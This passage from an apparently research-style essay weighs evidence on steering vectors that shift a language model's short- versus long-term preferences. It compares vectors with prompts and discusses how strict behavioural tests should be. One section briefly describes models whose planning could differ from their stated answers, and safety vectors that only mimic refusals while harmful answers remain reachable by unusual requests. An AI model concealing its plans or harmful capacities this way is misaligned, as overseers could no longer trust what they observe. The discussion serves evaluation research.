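The evidence for the third claim is thinner. The random vectors show that the direction matters, but Mráz and Shenk did not compare it with a vector for abstraction or caution. They also did not check broadly for side effects. Their only test of another ability was travel planning, where the score fell at the highest steering strength. They acknowledge these limits and say they may be steering a "broader short-term/long-term answer register" instead of time preference alone.

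For the fourth claim, Mráz and Shenk showed that the effect had the same direction at every layer tested and carried over from written answers to money. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer can all change how well steering works. Mráz and Shenk varied the dataset and the layer, but used few templates and a single model. Their choice of layers and strengths was exploratory, they switched off the model's reasoning, and they didn't report how many individual prompts moved the wrong way. Their evidence supports the first claim and part of the second, for one model, although a reader could take their abstract's conclusion that a model's preferences are steerable as the fourth claim about models in general.

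They don't make the fifth claim, and one of their results shows they are far from being able to. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, told short-term from long-term answers better than their vector did, with 99 percent accuracy against 96 on answers with time words and 84 against 77 on those without. So at least two directions separate the answers well, and they steered with only one. No evidence yet shows that it is the direction the model itself uses.

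Many of the missing tests would take little computing time. The money test took about 24 hours for seven layers and eleven strengths. At that rate, running all 768 questions at one layer with a rival vector, in both directions and without steering, would take about an hour. Swapping the order of the sums would take about another hour.

The first DLPFC experiment has nearly the opposite strengths. Figner and colleagues controlled well for specificity by stimulating the other side of the head, using a sham, and testing choices between two delayed rewards. Their evidence for the first claim is weaker, with 18 people in the key group and no published direct replication. Their evidence partly supports the second claim. They measured the share of immediate choices, not a discount rate, but the unchanged choices between delayed rewards count against a general rise in noise. Support for the third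 is also partial, because such small groups could easily have hidden a change in the control tasks. They didn't test the fourth, and later experiments disagree. The fifth claim, for a brain region, is that it restrains impulses when nobody is stimulating it. Figner and colleagues claim this in their abstract, which describes "causal evidence" for a self-control mechanism, although all the evidence it reports is behavioural. They had suggested that the region acts after people have valued the options, but the scans in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* suggest that it affects the valuing itself.

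### Comparing a vector with a prompt

Anyone who claims practical control over a model's patience needs to show that the steering vector can do something better than a written instruction can. A developer can write an instruction in a minute, without access to the model's activations. Mráz and Shenk didn't compare their vector with such an instruction.

How well prompting steers a model depends on how the prompt is written. Yang and colleagues' SteerScope study compared a fixed sentence, with the name of the concept filled in, to a short set of instructions that a language model wrote for each concept. In the smaller Gemma model, the fixed sentence raised the concept score by 0.77 points, against 0.96 for the tailored instructions, and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. A steering team that tried only the fixed sentence would have underestimated what prompting can do.

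Mráz and Shenk tried 98 combinations of layer and strength in their test with written answers. A fair comparison of steering with prompting would let the prompt writer try many wordings too, on the same development questions, and then test the best vector and the best prompt on new ones. The two should also have equal effects when compared. If both raise the share of advice to wait from 55 to 75 percent, the better one does less harm to arithmetic, relevance and other preferences.

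The comparison should include unfamiliar conditions and measure side effects there, because these can grow even when the intended effect doesn't change. Yang and colleagues tested their methods in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The simplest steering method, which is closest to Mráz and Shenk's, raised the concept score by about as much in the other languages as in English. But it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much, by about 0.6 points each. On a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, this method kept 46 percent of its benefit outside English, while the tailored prompt kept all of its benefit.

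Prompts can also show whether a test works. In Xu and Sun's experiments, prompts for the two ethical theories moved the scores far apart, so the scoring method could detect a difference. Without this result, crude scoring could have explained why the vectors failed to separate the theories. If neither a prompt nor a vector changed a model's choices about money, the questions would be the first thing to suspect.

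A vector can still be worth using even if a prompt works better. Its strength is easy to adjust in small steps, which a prompt doesn't allow, and some of the learned steering methods in SteerScope expressed concepts more strongly than any prompt did. Comparing the two also has no bearing on the fifth claim, because a prompt may change patience more effectively than a vector without revealing anything about where the model represents it.

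### How strict the tests should be

Some people see steering as engineering and think tests of behaviour are enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a developer who wants a model's advice to be patient can likewise measure that advice directly. Evidence about mechanism is slow to collect, often open to more than one reading, and may also be irrelevant. Braun found that vectors pointing in different directions steered a behaviour about equally well, so a developer gains little by showing that one of them is the model's own. SteerScope is a good example of how much this approach can achieve, because none of its 15 measures depends on an explanation of how steering works.

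Others object that a change in the model's answers is not enough evidence when safety depends on the vector. Yuan and Vlachos give the example of a vector meant to suppress harmful answers. If it only makes the words of a refusal more likely, the model can still produce harmful answers, and an unusual request may bring them out. Mráz and Shenk raise a similar worry about models that plan further ahead than their answers suggest. A vector that makes such a model talk about the short term without changing how it plans would make the problem harder to see.

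Rare failures are a further difficulty. If a steered model gives n independent answers without a single failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is about:

p = 3 / n

After 300 clean answers, the model could still fail once in every 100 answers. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean answers, and ruling out one in a million takes three million. A savings app with 100,000 conversations a day and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would give bad advice about 100 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will actually ask. That is often reasonable for a savings app, but not when someone is searching for a request that defeats the vector.

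Behavioural tests can also give conflicting results. Luo and colleagues tested models with users who were right or wrong. When they scored fixed answers, Qwen3-14B passed and DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed. When the models wrote their own answers and three people rated them, the result was reversed. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and Qwen only 2 points more often. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to replace the human raters. A claim that steering works in tests must therefore rest on tests that match how people will use the model.

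A strict test is useful only if some vector can pass it. Luo and colleagues checked this with a vector for continuing an English text in French. The vector passed their complete test, including the worst cases, in both Qwen and DeepSeek, though a small departure from the test's statistical assumptions could have overturned these results.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what counts as evidence. Yuan and Vlachos showed that their vector was misleading mainly by checking the steered model's answers to well-chosen questions, so behavioural tests can rule out some false explanations without access to a model's activations. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust a vector on inputs unlike those in the tests. The fourth claim, limited to a tool's model and questions, is enough if the inputs are predictable and mistakes are easy to see and correct, as with a tool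 that drafts savings plans for a person to check.

When failures are hidden or someone is trying to cause them, developers also need evidence for the third claim, a limit on rare failures, and some understanding of which inputs could make the vector fail. They need evidence for the fifth claim only if they want to use the direction to infer an unsteered model's plans.
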